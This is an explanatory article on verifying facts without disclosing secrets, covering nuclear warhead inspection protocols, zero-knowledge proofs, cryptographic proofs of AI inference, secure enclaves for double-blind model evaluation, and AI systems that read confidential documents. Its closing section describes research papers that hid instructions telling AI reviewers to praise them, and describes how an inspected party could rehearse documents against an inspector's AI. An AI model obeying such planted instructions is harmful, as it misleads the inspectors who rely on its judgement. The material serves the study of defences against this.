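| One steel cube added | 133 | Less than 1 in 10¹⁶ |
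| One steel cube removed | 88 | About 3 in 10¹⁶ |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 17.9 | 1.3% |

The last result depends on the false-alarm rate the parties have agreed to accept. The inspector rejects the object with the aluminium cube if that rate is 5%, but passes it if the rate is 1%. Philippe and colleagues recommend a tighter criterion or repeated tests for differences this small.

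The experiment supports the physics, but only with simple objects, from one angle, at one energy, and without nuclear material. Every preload matched the reference, so the experiment did not test the random pairing. The scatter was also larger than it should be in the ideal protocol, partly because of the calibration and partly because of errors in the radiographs that the host uses to work out the preloads. The scatter from the radiographs depends on how many neutrons get through the reference, so it could gradually leak information if the same preloads were used for many inspections. The host can make it as small as it likes by taking more radiographs in advance.

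Vavrek and colleagues tested a different design at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that responds directly to isotopes. A beam of photons with energies of up to 2.52 MeV passes through the object and strikes a foil. Each isotope in the object removes photons at particular energies, which weakens the signal from the same isotope in the foil. The host makes the foil in secret, so the inspector can compare the readings from two objects but cannot separate the object's contribution from the foil's. The team could distinguish mock warheads containing depleted uranium from hoaxes with high confidence in realistic measurement times. Unlike the bubble-detector protocol, which produces flat readings, this design produces scrambled ones, so it hides the object's composition from the inspector only if the foil's composition stays secret.

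Another design came from Peter Marleau, a Sandia physicist who had led a critical review of the bubble-detector protocol. R&D World describes his system, CONFIDANTE, as a zero-knowledge proof that uses a fast-neutron imaging detector.

### Where the protocol can fail

Marleau's panel of specialists in cryptography, radiation detection and arms control met at Sandia in September 2014 to examine the *Nature* proposal. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues (2015) conclude in *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* that the proposal moves the problem of authentication elsewhere. The measurements show only that the objects match one another, so every object the host declares could match and still be an empty container.

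Taking the reference warhead from a missile on active duty is a sensible precaution, because a country that put fakes on its missiles would weaken its own defences. But somebody must then guard that warhead on the way to the test site and between inspections, because every later comparison uses it. An information barrier that stores a template needs the reference warhead only once, but both sides must then protect the template.

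The protocol's privacy depends on accurate alignment and the correct neutron dose. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, in *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, a shorter paper on the same review, point out that if an object sits slightly to one side of its expected position, the counts will be too high along one side of each internal edge and too low along the other, which traces the outline of the parts. A misalignment too small to notice in one inspection could become visible when an inspector combines the results of many. An error in the neutron dose could also reveal information. In the extreme case, if the beam never came on, the detectors would show only the preload, which is a negative of the warhead.

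However, a false alarm caused purely by chance reveals nothing about the design. If the objects match and the equipment works, even an unusual set of counts is only noise around N_max. An honest host only has to repeat the measurement, and is much better off than a driver whose car triggers a false alert from a drug dog. The main risk for an honest host is a mechanical error.

The designers and the Sandia panel both suggest shuffling the detectors before anyone counts the bubbles. The inspectors could then see that some counts were wrong, but not where. The panel cautions that the spread of the counts might still reveal something. Glaser and Goldston also suggest letting the host see the results first. Someone photographs the detectors without developing the film, the host checks in private that the counts are flat, and the inspectors later compare the released detectors with the photographs.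 The film acts as a commitment, because the host cannot alter the detectors without contradicting it. But the host could refuse to release a bad result, and the panel warns that a right to withhold results would undo much of the benefit of the inspectors' random choice. The parties would probably have to treat a refusal as a failed test.

Showing that the equipment rejects fakes poses a similar difficulty. Inspectors will want to see a rejection, but one involving a real preload reveals part of that preload. The host could demonstrate rejection with harmless objects, like the cubes at Princeton, but this would not prove that the equipment can detect a subtle fake of a real warhead.

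The panel also found that the comparison with cryptography is limited. A computer can repeat a mathematical test thousands of times, whereas one neutron measurement may take tens of minutes to hours. The panel doubted that more than tens of measurements per object would be practical. A mathematical zero-knowledge proof is also designed to convince only the person who takes part, but in arms control, other countries may want evidence that the host and the inspector did not stage the result together.

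The inspectors' last-minute choice impressed the panel most. It works with any instrument that responds to the relevant properties, including an ordinary information barrier. It gives the inspectors an active part in a measurement that the host otherwise controls, and it also reduces how much they have to trust the equipment.

### Managed access

The same conflict arises under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, when inspectors have to check whole sites rather than objects that fit in a container. Any member state can ask for a *challenge inspection* of a site in another member's territory. The host cannot refuse, but it may limit what the inspectors see, under rules called *managed access*.

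The Convention's Verification Annex allows the host to remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and displays, and log off computers. The host can also limit sample analysis to checking whether listed chemicals or their breakdown products are present, and it can ask inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering them all. In exceptional cases, it can admit only individual inspectors to a particular area. The two sides negotiate the details, including where the inspectors go, during the visit.

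Most of these measures do by hand what the warhead instruments do with hardware. A cloth over a control panel works like the case of an information barrier. Restricted sample analysis is an attribute test because it gives a yes or no about a short list of chemicals and leaves out the rest of a company's recipe. The buildings chosen for inspection are a random sample.

A host that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to settle the inspectors' concern in another way. If inspectors suspect that a shroud hides a chemical reactor, the host might let them measure the covered object to show that it is too small, or let one inspector look under a corner of the shroud. The host and inspectors can't negotiate such compromises during an inspection if a sealed instrument does the checking. Inspectors walking through a plant can also notice something that nobody had thought to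 test for.

Managed access has no equivalent of N_max. Nobody can calculate the detection probability of a negotiated walk through a factory, and each additional shroud lowers it. An inspector also cannot forget what he has seen, so the Sandia panel regarded showing him a secret result as equivalent to handing it over. No member requested a challenge inspection in the Convention's first 25 years, so the evidence that managed access works under real suspicion comes from practice runs.

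Inspectors would have to pass through a weapons site to reach a warhead, so an inspection would need managed access as well as an instrument. Britain and Norway made managed access the focus of their second exercise, held in Britain in 2010.

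## Proving a fact with cryptography instead of records

The warhead protocol is based on the zero-knowledge proof, an idea from mathematics that Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in the 1980s. In the mathematical version, which has no equipment to misalign, a *prover* holds a secret and a *verifier* wants to know whether a statement about it is true. Blum (1986), in *How to Prove a Theorem So No One Else Can Claim It*, calls what the verifier gets "highly convincing (but not absolutely certain) evidence".

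### Colouring a map

Suppose a prover claims that a certain map can be coloured with three colours so that no two regions with a common border have the same colour. On a large map, such a colouring is easy to check but can be extremely hard to find. The prover has one and wants to prove that it exists without showing it. This example uses a small map with 100 borders to keep the numbers simple.

1. The prover shuffles the colours at random, for example by turning every red region blue, every blue region green and every green region red.
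2. The prover makes a separate commitment (the cryptographic seal described earlier) to the colour of each region, and gives all the commitments to the verifier.
3. The verifier picks one border at random.
4. The prover opens the commitments for the two regions on either side of it. The verifier checks them against the seals and checks that the colours differ.
5. They start again with a new shuffle and new commitments.

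A prover with a valid colouring passes every time. If no valid colouring exists, at least one border has the same colour on both sides whatever colours the prover commits to, and the verifier has at least a 1 in 100 chance of picking such a border. One round is weak evidence, since a false claim survives it up to 99% of the time, but the chance of surviving k rounds is at most 0.99^k, which falls below one in a million after 1,375 rounds.

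Unlike most checks, this one reveals no more when it is repeated. In each round, the verifier sees two different colours, and the shuffle makes all six ordered pairs equally likely whatever the original colouring was, so the verifier could have got the same result by rolling a die. Red in one round has no connection with red in the next, so the verifier cannot combine the rounds. If the prover reused a single shuffle, the verifier could piece the colouring together border by border.

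The number of rounds needed depends on how likely a cheating prover is to pass each one. Suppose the prover claims that two balls are different colours, but they look identical to the verifier, who is colour-blind. The verifier hides the balls behind their back, either swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. A prover who can see a difference can always answer correctly. If the balls were the same colour, the prover would have to guess and would be right half the time. The chance of 20 correct guesses in a row is one in 1,048,576, so 20 rounds give about the same assurance as 1,375 rounds with the map. The verifier gains this assurance that the colours differ without learning which ball is which colour.

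### Why a forged record shows that nothing leaked

To show that a proof leaks nothing, cryptographers describe a *simulator*, a procedure that produces a convincing record of the proof without knowing the secret.

For the map, the simulator picks a border, gives the regions on either side different random colours, and fills in the rest with anything. It commits to all of this and then draws a border at random, as the verifier would. If the draw matches the border it prepared, it keeps the round. Otherwise it discards the round and tries again. This takes about 100 attempts for each round it keeps, or 137,500 for the whole record, which is trivial for a computer.

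The forged record looks like a real one, with sealed colours, a random border and two opened colours that differ. The unopened commitments contain nonsense instead of a valid colouring, but nobody can tell without breaking the seals. So the verifier can work out nothing from a real record that they couldn't have worked out from one they forged alone. Taking part therefore teaches them only that the claim is true.

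The forgery does not help a cheating prover in a live session, because the verifier will not let the prover discard failed rounds. But because a record can be forged, such a proof convinces only the person who takes part.

A prover who needs to convince many people can hash the commitments and use the result, instead of a verifier's choices, to determine which borders to open. The whole proof is then a file that anyone can check later. However, a cheating prover can retry in private until the hash picks borders that don't expose the cheating. A one-in-a-million chance of success per attempt is therefore far too high, because a computer can make a million attempts quickly. In *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a system for AI models discussed below, the chance is about 2⁻¹⁰³ per attempt, so even a billion billion attempts would almost certainly fail.

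Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson first presented the map procedure in 1986, in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*. They showed that, if secure encryption exists, the same approach works for any claim whose evidence a computer can check quickly, because a computer can translate such a claim into a map that can be filled with three colours only if the claim is true. Goldreich (2003) notes that any commitment scheme can serve as the seals. Modern systems use more efficient translations, but the 1986 result explains why the method can apply to a birth date, a warhead's history or an AI model.

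### Showing one fact from a signed credential

*Selective disclosure* makes each fact on a document verifiable on its own, unlike a birth date cut out of a driving licence. The licensing office makes separate commitments to the name, the address, the birth date and the statement "over eighteen", then signs the list of commitments. At a bar, the customer's phone sends the signed list and reveals only "over eighteen". The bar can check that the office signed the list and that nobody has altered it, without seeing the other facts. The office can also tie the credential to a key stored in the phone, which the phone uses to answer a random challenge from the bar. This stops someone who has only copied the credential, but not someone who has borrowed the phone.

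This method can reveal only facts that the issuer signed. If the credential has no entry for "over twenty-one", the customer has to reveal the birth date. A zero-knowledge proof is more flexible, because the phone can prove that the signed birth date is at least 21 years ago without revealing it. But a verifier that can ask about any age limit needs at most seven questions to find the age, in years, of anyone under 80, so the phone has to limit what each verifier can ask.

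Selective disclosure also allows a customer's visits to be linked, because the list of commitments and its signature are the same at every visit, just as a licence number is. A credential is *unlinkable* if two bars that compare records cannot tell that they served the same person.

The office can keep bars from linking a customer's visits by issuing a batch of credentials, each with new random numbers in its commitments, and having the phone use each one only once. The office could still recognise its own credentials if it kept copies and obtained the bars' records. A zero-knowledge proof prevents both the bars and the office from recognising the customer, because the phone proves that it holds a valid signature from the office without showing the signature. A name or network address sent elsewhere in the exchange would still link two visits, however good the proof is.

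Unlinkability makes abuse harder to notice. One adult could answer age checks for a thousand teenagers, and no website could tell that the answers all came from the same credential. Commonly, the phone addresses this by calculating a code from the credential that stays the same on each website but differs between websites. Each site can then limit how often a credential is used, but it also learns which visits came from the same person.

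### Proving which AI model gave an answer

A customer who sends a question to a hosted AI model gets back only text, so the provider could have used a cheaper model than the one advertised. An auditor faces the edit problem described earlier, since the public may get a different model from the one the auditor tested. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), evaluation results may not hold for a modified version, but proving which version is running appears feasible with current methods.

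The provider begins by publishing a commitment to the model's weights. The model then carries out billions of simple calculations to answer a question, and the provider has to prove that all of them were correct. The provider encodes the numbers as polynomials, because revealing them a few at a time would take far too many rounds. Two different polynomials of degree one million can agree at no more than a million points. If the verifier picks a point at random from about 2¹²⁴ possibilities, the number Solberg uses, a wrong polynomial gives the right value with a probability of only about 2⁻¹⁰⁴. The check will therefore almost certainly catch even a single error in the calculation.

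On 2 November 2026 the AI developer Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that produces such proofs. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion weights, about 17 billion of which are active for each token (a word or part of a word). FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second on one H100, a data-centre graphics chip. Checking the proof for a 1,024-token request takes about 21 seconds on one processor thread. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), Anthropic reports that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, which would take about nine seconds at FlashProve's rate.

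Solberg's Sable handles longer texts. It proves all 64 layers of Qwen2.5-32B, a model with about 32 billion weights, in 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens and 398 seconds for 16,384. But its proofs are not zero-knowledge, because each one gives the verifier some values calculated from hidden numbers. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reconstruct the weights. For now, Sable is suitable for models whose weights are already public.

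| System | Model in the main test | Proving speed | Time compared with running the model | Are the weights hidden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | 400 billion weights | 110 tokens a second | 72 to 94 times | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion weights | 44 tokens a second | 41 to 50 times | Not after about 19,000 proofs |

The time ratios for FlashProve and Sable are not directly comparable, because FlashProve is measured against vLLM, a widely used program for running models, and Sable against Solberg's own software. The company Attestable reports 53 to 77 tokens a second with another model but, according to Infobae, has not published its code. Attestable labels its figures alpha results, according to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*.

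### Exact arithmetic and ordinary replies

FlashProve and Sable prove calculations done in whole numbers, while AI companies normally run their models with rounded decimals. The rounding can vary with the hardware and the order of the additions, so the same model can give slightly different results for the same question. A small difference may change one word of a reply, which then changes everything after it.

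Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that none of 192 stored replies generated in the ordinary way matched the first choice of FlashProve's whole-number model at every token. Solberg cites tests in which FlashProve's first choice differed from the ordinary model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. Even at the lower rate, if the differences were independent, fewer than one in a thousand 100-token replies would match throughout. An honest provider that kept using its ordinary software would therefore fail an exact check nearly every time, so the check, though sound, is far from complete in the terms used earlier.

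The provider can avoid this by serving the whole-number model to its customers, though this loses some quality. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Solberg found that whole-number versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on tests.

The verifier could instead accept answers that are nearly right. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher unconnected with Anthropic's team, proposes checking random blocks of the ordinary calculation and allowing for rounding. At the default setting, just under half of the computation can be wrong in every reply without the check failing. If at least half is wrong, each sampled block has at least an even chance of exposing it, so the chance that all 105 samples miss it is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁵. A cheat who makes 2⁶⁴ attempts then has less than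 one chance in 2⁴⁰ of success. Lowering the tolerance to a tenth requires 691 samples and about 6.6 times as much proving work.

Song argues that a tolerance of one half is enough to catch realistic fraud, because a provider that sends a question to a cheaper model gets nearly every block wrong. That is reasonable for a customer worried about being overcharged, but much less reassuring for an inspector looking for a small, deliberate change to a model's behaviour. Song's main complete test also used a model with only 0.6 billion weights, and nobody has yet constructed the simulator needed to prove that the fast version does not leak secret information.

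*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that gives up more assurance for speed. The provider commits to the whole calculation in 5.8 milliseconds and opens a few random paths through it, whereas an older zero-knowledge system took 388 seconds to prove a run of a model with 7 billion weights. But the opened paths include some of the model's weights, so the faster method reveals more than the zero-knowledge proof does.

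### How far this is from frontier models

FlashProve has shown that a proof can cover a model with hundreds of billions of weights, so the length of the text is now a bigger obstacle than the number of weights. FlashProve handles only 1,024 tokens, far fewer than in many real conversations, and the longest text Solberg reports proving is 16,384 tokens. Part of the work of proving grows with the square of the length. FlashProve also requires the model to choose its words without randomness, and it hides the weights but not the model's architecture. Infobae reports Anthropic's warning that the time taken to produce a proof might leak information about the weights.

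A provider that proved every answer would need dozens of times as much computing power, but proving a random sample would take much less. Suppose a provider commits to a million answers and then has to prove one in a thousand, chosen at random after it commits. If proving an answer takes 40 to 95 times as much computing power as running the model, this adds roughly 4% to 10% to the total the provider uses. If it had secretly sent 1% of the questions to a cheaper model, the sample would have an over 99.99% chance of including at least one of those 10,000 answers. The verifier has to see the questions and answers it checks, so having customers check their own would be more private.

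The software is another source of doubt. Anthropic's team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify the security of the protocol and of a slow verifier. The fast verifier agreed with the slow one on every test proof, but Help Net Security reports that the team does not guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match.

### Test scores and training

A proof that a model reached a test score can combine proofs of its answers. Solberg ran 2,000 questions from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test, with prompts averaging about 700 tokens. FlashProve normally checks only the next token after a text, which is enough for a multiple-choice answer. If every prompt fitted its 1,024-token limit, proving the 2,000 answers would take one H100 about five hours at the published speed. An auditor could do that for an occasional test, but a test that requires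 long written answers would take much more computing time.

*zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports a related kind of proof for models with 125 million to 13 billion weights. The proof shows how well the committed weights predict a public text of 512 tokens, and takes between 15.7 and 130.6 seconds, not counting the time to commit to the weights. It is evidence about the finished model, however its developer produced it.

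Proving how a developer trained a model is much harder. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that training takes a long time, often uses randomness, and requires orders of magnitude more computation than answering a question. At the 40-to-1 cost ratio of the best results for proving answers, proving a $100 million training run would cost $4 billion. Most early work on training proofs concerned simple models such as decision trees, according to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025). *ZKBoost* (2026) extends the approach to XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees, but XGBoost models are tiny compared with a large language model.

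### A valid proof about a false record

*ZKBoost* defines a proof of training as sound if a prover can produce it only by knowing a dataset and a model trained on it. The definition does not require the dataset to be true. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) explicitly excludes attacks in which the provider forges the committed dataset or chooses it freely.

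Suppose a developer trains a model on books, some of them pirated, and commits to the dataset. A proof of training would reveal whether the developer had left the pirated books out of the commitment, because training on the remaining books would give different weights. But it would not reveal that the developer had included the pirated books and falsely labeled them "licensed", because the training calculation would still be correct.

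A badly chosen property can also mislead a verifier even when every record is genuine. For example, a developer can prove that a model got an excellent test score when the model was trained on the test questions. A proof that a certain model wrote an answer does not show that the answer is true. Song also notes that the proof does not show whether information from outside tools, such as a web page the model consulted, is true.

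One remedy is to have whoever creates a record sign it. If hospitals sign their patients' records, a developer can prove in zero knowledge that every record in its dataset has a signature from an approved hospital. This reveals almost nothing about the patients, but the verifier still has to trust the hospitals.

An auditor can also open a random sample of the committed records and compare them with other evidence. This shows the auditor those records in full and gives a good idea of what the rest contain. The method works only if the auditor can recognise a false record, which might mean asking a publisher about a licence.

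For a model, the auditor can sign the commitment to the version it tested, and customers can check that their answers come from the same version. This deals with the edit problem and reveals very little, since the only thing outsiders learn is when the developer changes the model. However, the auditor has to repeat the tests after each change.

If doubts remain, the auditor can ask further questions without seeing the data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes ZkAudit, in which a developer commits to its data and weights, proves that training on the data produced the weights, and then answers an auditor's questions with more proofs. An auditor who distrusted the "licensed" labels could ask how many documents contain a particular passage from a novel. The parties need to limit how much the answers reveal in combination.

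A reviewer who could read all the training data might also notice the test questions in it, even if nobody thought to ask for a proof that they weren't there. But such a review exposes far more data than any of these remedies.

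## Letting a sealed computer or an AI system read the data

A human reviewer who reads secret material still knows it afterwards. The two sides can avoid this by having a machine read the material, release only the answer they agreed on beforehand, and erase the rest. The machine can be a sealed computer running an ordinary program, or an AI system that reads documents much as a person would.

### How one run works

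A *secure enclave* is a part of a processor that hides data from whoever operates the machine. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) explain in *Double Blind Evals* that the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, from which the chip derives a private signing key. The manufacturer vouches for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory.

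The signing key makes *attestation* possible. The chip hashes each layer of software as it loads and signs the hashes. An outsider who has the source code can build the same software, hash it and compare the hashes. If they match, the outsider knows which program is running before handing over any data.

Suppose an AI developer wants to keep its model's weights secret, and an evaluator wants to keep its test questions secret. The evaluator has good reason to, because a model that has trained on the questions will score too well. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current arrangements protect evaluators' secrets especially poorly. With an enclave, a test could go as follows:

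1. One side rents the enclave. This lets it switch the enclave off, but gives it no other special power.
2. Each side asks for the signed hashes and compares them with those of software it trusts. The request includes a random number, which shows that the reply is not an old one.
3. The developer supplies a mock model, so the evaluator can write a test without seeing the real one.
4. Each side encrypts its material so that only the enclave can read it. The developer uploads the weights and the code that runs them, and the evaluator uploads the questions and the scoring program.
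5. Each side reviews the other's code. The enclave runs nothing until both have approved.
6. The enclave runs the test and sends the score to whoever the two sides agreed should have it.
7. The enclave shuts down and destroys its memory key, which makes any leftover data unreadable.

The review in step 5 is essential because an enclave would run even a program that printed the weights. If the program can output only a score from 0 to 1,000, each run reveals at most about 10 bits. But the code under review may contain trade secrets. Trask and Messing's team proposes letting each side black out parts of its code, while a tool confirms that the hidden parts use only approved functions, such as addition, that cannot send data out of the enclave.

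An enclave works like a programmable version of the information barrier used for warheads, but it is checked by attestation instead of by dismantling spare copies. It partly avoids the recursive oversight problem, because no human third party has to see the secrets. According to Trask and Messing's team, NVIDIA, which makes the chips, puts the extra computation at less than 5%, whereas the cryptographic proofs in the previous section took dozens of times as long as running the model. However, an enclave requires both sides to trust the chip's manufacturer as well as the mathematics.

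### Attesting to a property instead of a configuration

Attestation can disclose too much. In the IBM report *Property Attestation*, Poritz, Schunter and colleagues (2004) objected that a machine had to list all the software it was running when the verifier only wanted to know whether the machine was secure. The list could help identify the machine's owner. The verifier also had to recognise every acceptable combination of programs, which favoured familiar vendors over equally secure alternatives.

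With *property-based attestation*, the verifier learns only that the machine meets a requirement. In the IBM design, the machine sends its signed list to an intermediary, the *verification proxy*. The proxy looks up certificates stating which security properties each program has, then tells the verifier which properties the machine can guarantee. The proxy could be a company's firewall, acting for employees' computers, or it could run in a separate compartment of the inspected machine. A property can still reveal more than intended. For example, if the verifier accepts certificates for only one vendor's software, a pass reveals that the machine runs only that vendor's software.

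This design requires somebody to have examined the software. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, considers a developer who will show its program to nobody. The hash of a secret program tells the verifier that the same program is still running, but nothing about what it does. Imamura therefore proposes two enclaves that run publicly available software:

- The first builds the secret source code into a working program and signs a statement linking the hashes of the two.
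- The second audits the source code and signs a statement linking its hash to the result.

If both statements contain the same source-code hash, and the running program's hash matches the program hash in the first statement, the verifier knows that the program came from the audited code. For an AI model, the audit enclave could run a benchmark on the weights directly and sign the score.

The developer could still run many audits and show only the favourable ones. If a flawed program has a 10% chance of passing each of 20 independent audits, it has an 88% chance of passing at least one. Imamura recommends that verifiers specify which audits they require. The prototype covers only part of the scheme. It ran a standard security scanner on Python code inside an enclave and produced a signed result.

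### From stand-ins to real secrets

In 2024 OpenMined tried out an enclave evaluation with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues write in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that, to their knowledge, this was the first practical test of NVIDIA H100 enclaves for an AI evaluation across two organisations.

Anthropic's side hid the model's weights but not its architecture, and the institute hid its dataset. As stand-ins, they used GPT-2, a small public model, and five rows from CAMEL-bio, a public biology collection. A researcher wrote the evaluation using mock versions of the model and dataset. After both sides approved the code, the enclave ran the model on the five rows, sent the results to the researcher and shut down.

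The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Transferring the files, running the model and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest writing and approving the computation. Neither side had a real secret at stake, so the pilot tested the procedure much more than the security. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* says the pilot did not reach its central goal of protecting both organisations' actual confidential material.

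In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a test with real secrets, using Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whose weights Google keeps private. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, tested the model with prompts about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards. MLCommons, which produces AI benchmarks, had held these prompts in reserve, and no model had processed them before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own private prompts. The technical report describes the set-up but gives no scores.

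The announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), states that Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts. The technical report is more cautious. AVERI could not inspect all the code that ran Gemini because some of it was proprietary, a limit AVERI knew about and accepted. Outsiders cannot independently reproduce the exact build of the enclave's operating system, and Google's own service checks and signs the attestation. The evaluators therefore relied on Google at several points, since it owned the model, ran the cloud and vouched for the enclave.

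This protection is weaker than the word "cannot" implies, but it is still better than that of an ordinary interface, where Google would receive the prompts in readable form and promise not to keep them.

### Audits tied to the model in use

A good score is little use to the public if the developer then serves a different model. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by having the enclave publish a signed statement that links the score to the hashes of the model, the test code and the test data. When a customer later asks a question, another enclave loads the model, checks its hash against the statement, and signs the answer. The customer can then confirm that the answer came from the audited model, which solves the edit problem described earlier.

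Their prototype ran Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion weights, in Amazon enclaves that could not use a graphics chip. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on a graphics chip outside an enclave. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, which was 2.2 times as much as on the same kind of processor without an enclave, and about 48 times as much as on the graphics chip. (The paper's summary gives the second ratio as 21.7, but by its own price table that figure compares the graphics chip with an ordinary processor outside an enclave.)

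The team also had to compress the model to fit it into memory. The compressed version scored 51.4% on MMLU, the multiple-choice test mentioned earlier, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version. An audit of a compressed copy is therefore only a rough guide to the full model.

Newer chips reduce the overhead considerably. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) uses an Intel processor and an H100, both with built-in enclaves, to sign statements about how a developer prepared data, trained or fine-tuned a model, evaluated it and used it to answer questions. A verifier can link the statements to establish, for instance, that an answer came from a model fine-tuned on a particular dataset. The team reports that producing the statements adds less than 11% overhead to common operations already running in an enclave.

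Large datasets add more overhead. If the data stay on a disk outside the enclave, somebody could alter them during training, so the system has to hash each record as it reads it. Training usually reads records in random order, which would change an ordinary running hash. The team therefore uses a hash that is the same in any order, and attaches a position number to each record to expose any reshuffling. Calculating a statistic over a large collection of books this way took 577 minutes instead of 332, or 74% longer. Loading the whole collection into protected memory first made the extra time negligible.

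*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) calls it impractical to run entire fine-tuning or question-answering systems in enclaves for large models, because memory is limited and performance is slow. The H100 results weaken the objection about speed, but memory is still a problem. The chip used in the Gemini test has 80 gigabytes, so a model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, would need at least 13 such chips. Trask and Messing's team plan to link many enclaves. The report on the 2024 pilot warns that the timing of messages between the chips could then leak information about the model.

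### How far to trust the hardware

Every attestation depends on the chip's signing key staying secret. Attacks published in 2025 and 2026 showed that someone with physical access to a machine can extract the key from current enclaves at low cost and then sign false attestations. It therefore matters who hosts the machine, although most enclaves are designed as if it didn't. Imamura concludes that neither the developer nor anyone who wants its secrets should house the machine, and suggests a neutral cloud provider with tightly guarded data centres.

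A manufacturer can respond to a weakness in its chips by repairing their software and revoking the old certificates. Developers then have to repeat the affected audits. This restores confidence in the results, but it cannot protect weights or test questions that somebody has already copied.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on enclaves from different manufacturers, but point out that this increases assurance at the expense of confidentiality. Suppose there are two enclaves, and each has an independent 10% chance of being broken. If the verifier requires both to agree, someone can forge a result only if both are broken, which has a 1% chance. But someone can steal the data if either is broken, which has a 19% chance.

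How well an enclave protects data depends on the adversary. It works well against a curious employee or a cloud provider with no strong motive to cheat. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states.

### What an AI reader adds

An ordinary program can answer only questions that someone has been able to write as code. But an inspector might want to know whether managers played down a safety warning, or two companies might want to know whether their unpublished research plans overlap. Answering such questions requires reading the documents, which AI systems can now do.

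Scher and Thiergart suggest that a *mutually trusted AI system* could check complex properties without revealing anything else, though they say this depends on favourable developments in AI. Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues developed a similar idea in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible with Cryptography* (2025). Both parties give their secrets to a model they trust, which returns an answer within agreed limits and keeps nothing. Erasing what the model read is technically simple. If its weights do not change while it reads, deleting the session removes everything it took in, whereas a human inspector cannot erase what they have read.

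*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that audits of AI companies use an AI system to summarise or analyse information too sensitive to share with the auditors directly.

An enclave can show both parties which model read the data and what instructions it had. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) applies this approach to decisions about public grants. It cites a Microsoft service that publishes a list of approved versions of the model, software and instructions. Anthropic is researching a related method, *confidential inference*, in which only servers verified as trustworthy can read the encrypted data.

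### Clio and its successors

AI companies already use AI to read their own users' conversations. Anthropic described its system, Clio, in December 2024. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details. Software groups similar summaries, and Claude writes a title and description for each group. Clio discards groups that are too small, and Claude checks the remaining descriptions for private information. An analyst can see a topic, such as help with debugging websites, and how common it is without reading the conversations.

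Anthropic's researchers tested Clio on artificial conversations with known topics, and it recovered the topics with 94% accuracy. Clio also uncovered a network of accounts producing spam, which was visible only across many conversations because no single one had broken the rules. Anthropic later used Clio for its Economic Index, a series of reports begun in February 2025 on the work tasks people use Claude for.

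Clio's privacy depends on Claude following its instructions and on the minimum group size. Neither sets a mathematical limit on what a description can reveal about one user. In 2025, Google researchers proposed a system called Urania that sets such a limit by adding differential privacy to a similar process, though this somewhat lowers the quality of the summaries.

Clio is weaker evidence for inspections of an adversary. Anthropic ran it on data it already held, and most users had no reason to try to mislead it, unlike an inspected party that is hiding a violation.

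### Errors and manipulation

An attestation can prove that a particular model read particular documents under particular instructions, but not that the model's conclusion was right. The inspector can plant known violations among harmless documents to estimate how likely the model is to detect one, but it may be far less likely to detect violations that someone has disguised to fool that model.

The inspected party often writes the documents, so it can include instructions to the AI that reads them. In July 2025 Nikkei Asia reported finding 17 research papers with hidden instructions for AI reviewers to praise them. Some were in white text or tiny print, which a person would probably miss. An inspector can search for crude tricks like these. It is harder to stop a company from testing drafts on its own copy of the AI until one passes. Attestation can make this testing easier, because the company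 can use it to learn exactly which model and instructions the inspector is using.

The inspector can make rehearsal harder by requiring the inspected party to commit to the documents first, and then choosing the reader or the questions at random from an agreed list. Records that outsiders also hold, such as emails to suppliers, are harder to rewrite. The inspector could also keep the questions secret until afterwards, but then the inspected party could not check beforehand that the questions stayed within the agreed limits.

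An AI system that can write freely could put a trade secret in its summary, by mistake or because the inspector asked a leading question. Restricting it to "yes", "no" and "unclear" limits each answer to about 1.6 bits of information, but leaves the inspector no way to spot faulty reasoning. Requiring a supporting quotation would make errors easier to catch, but would also reveal the quoted passage.

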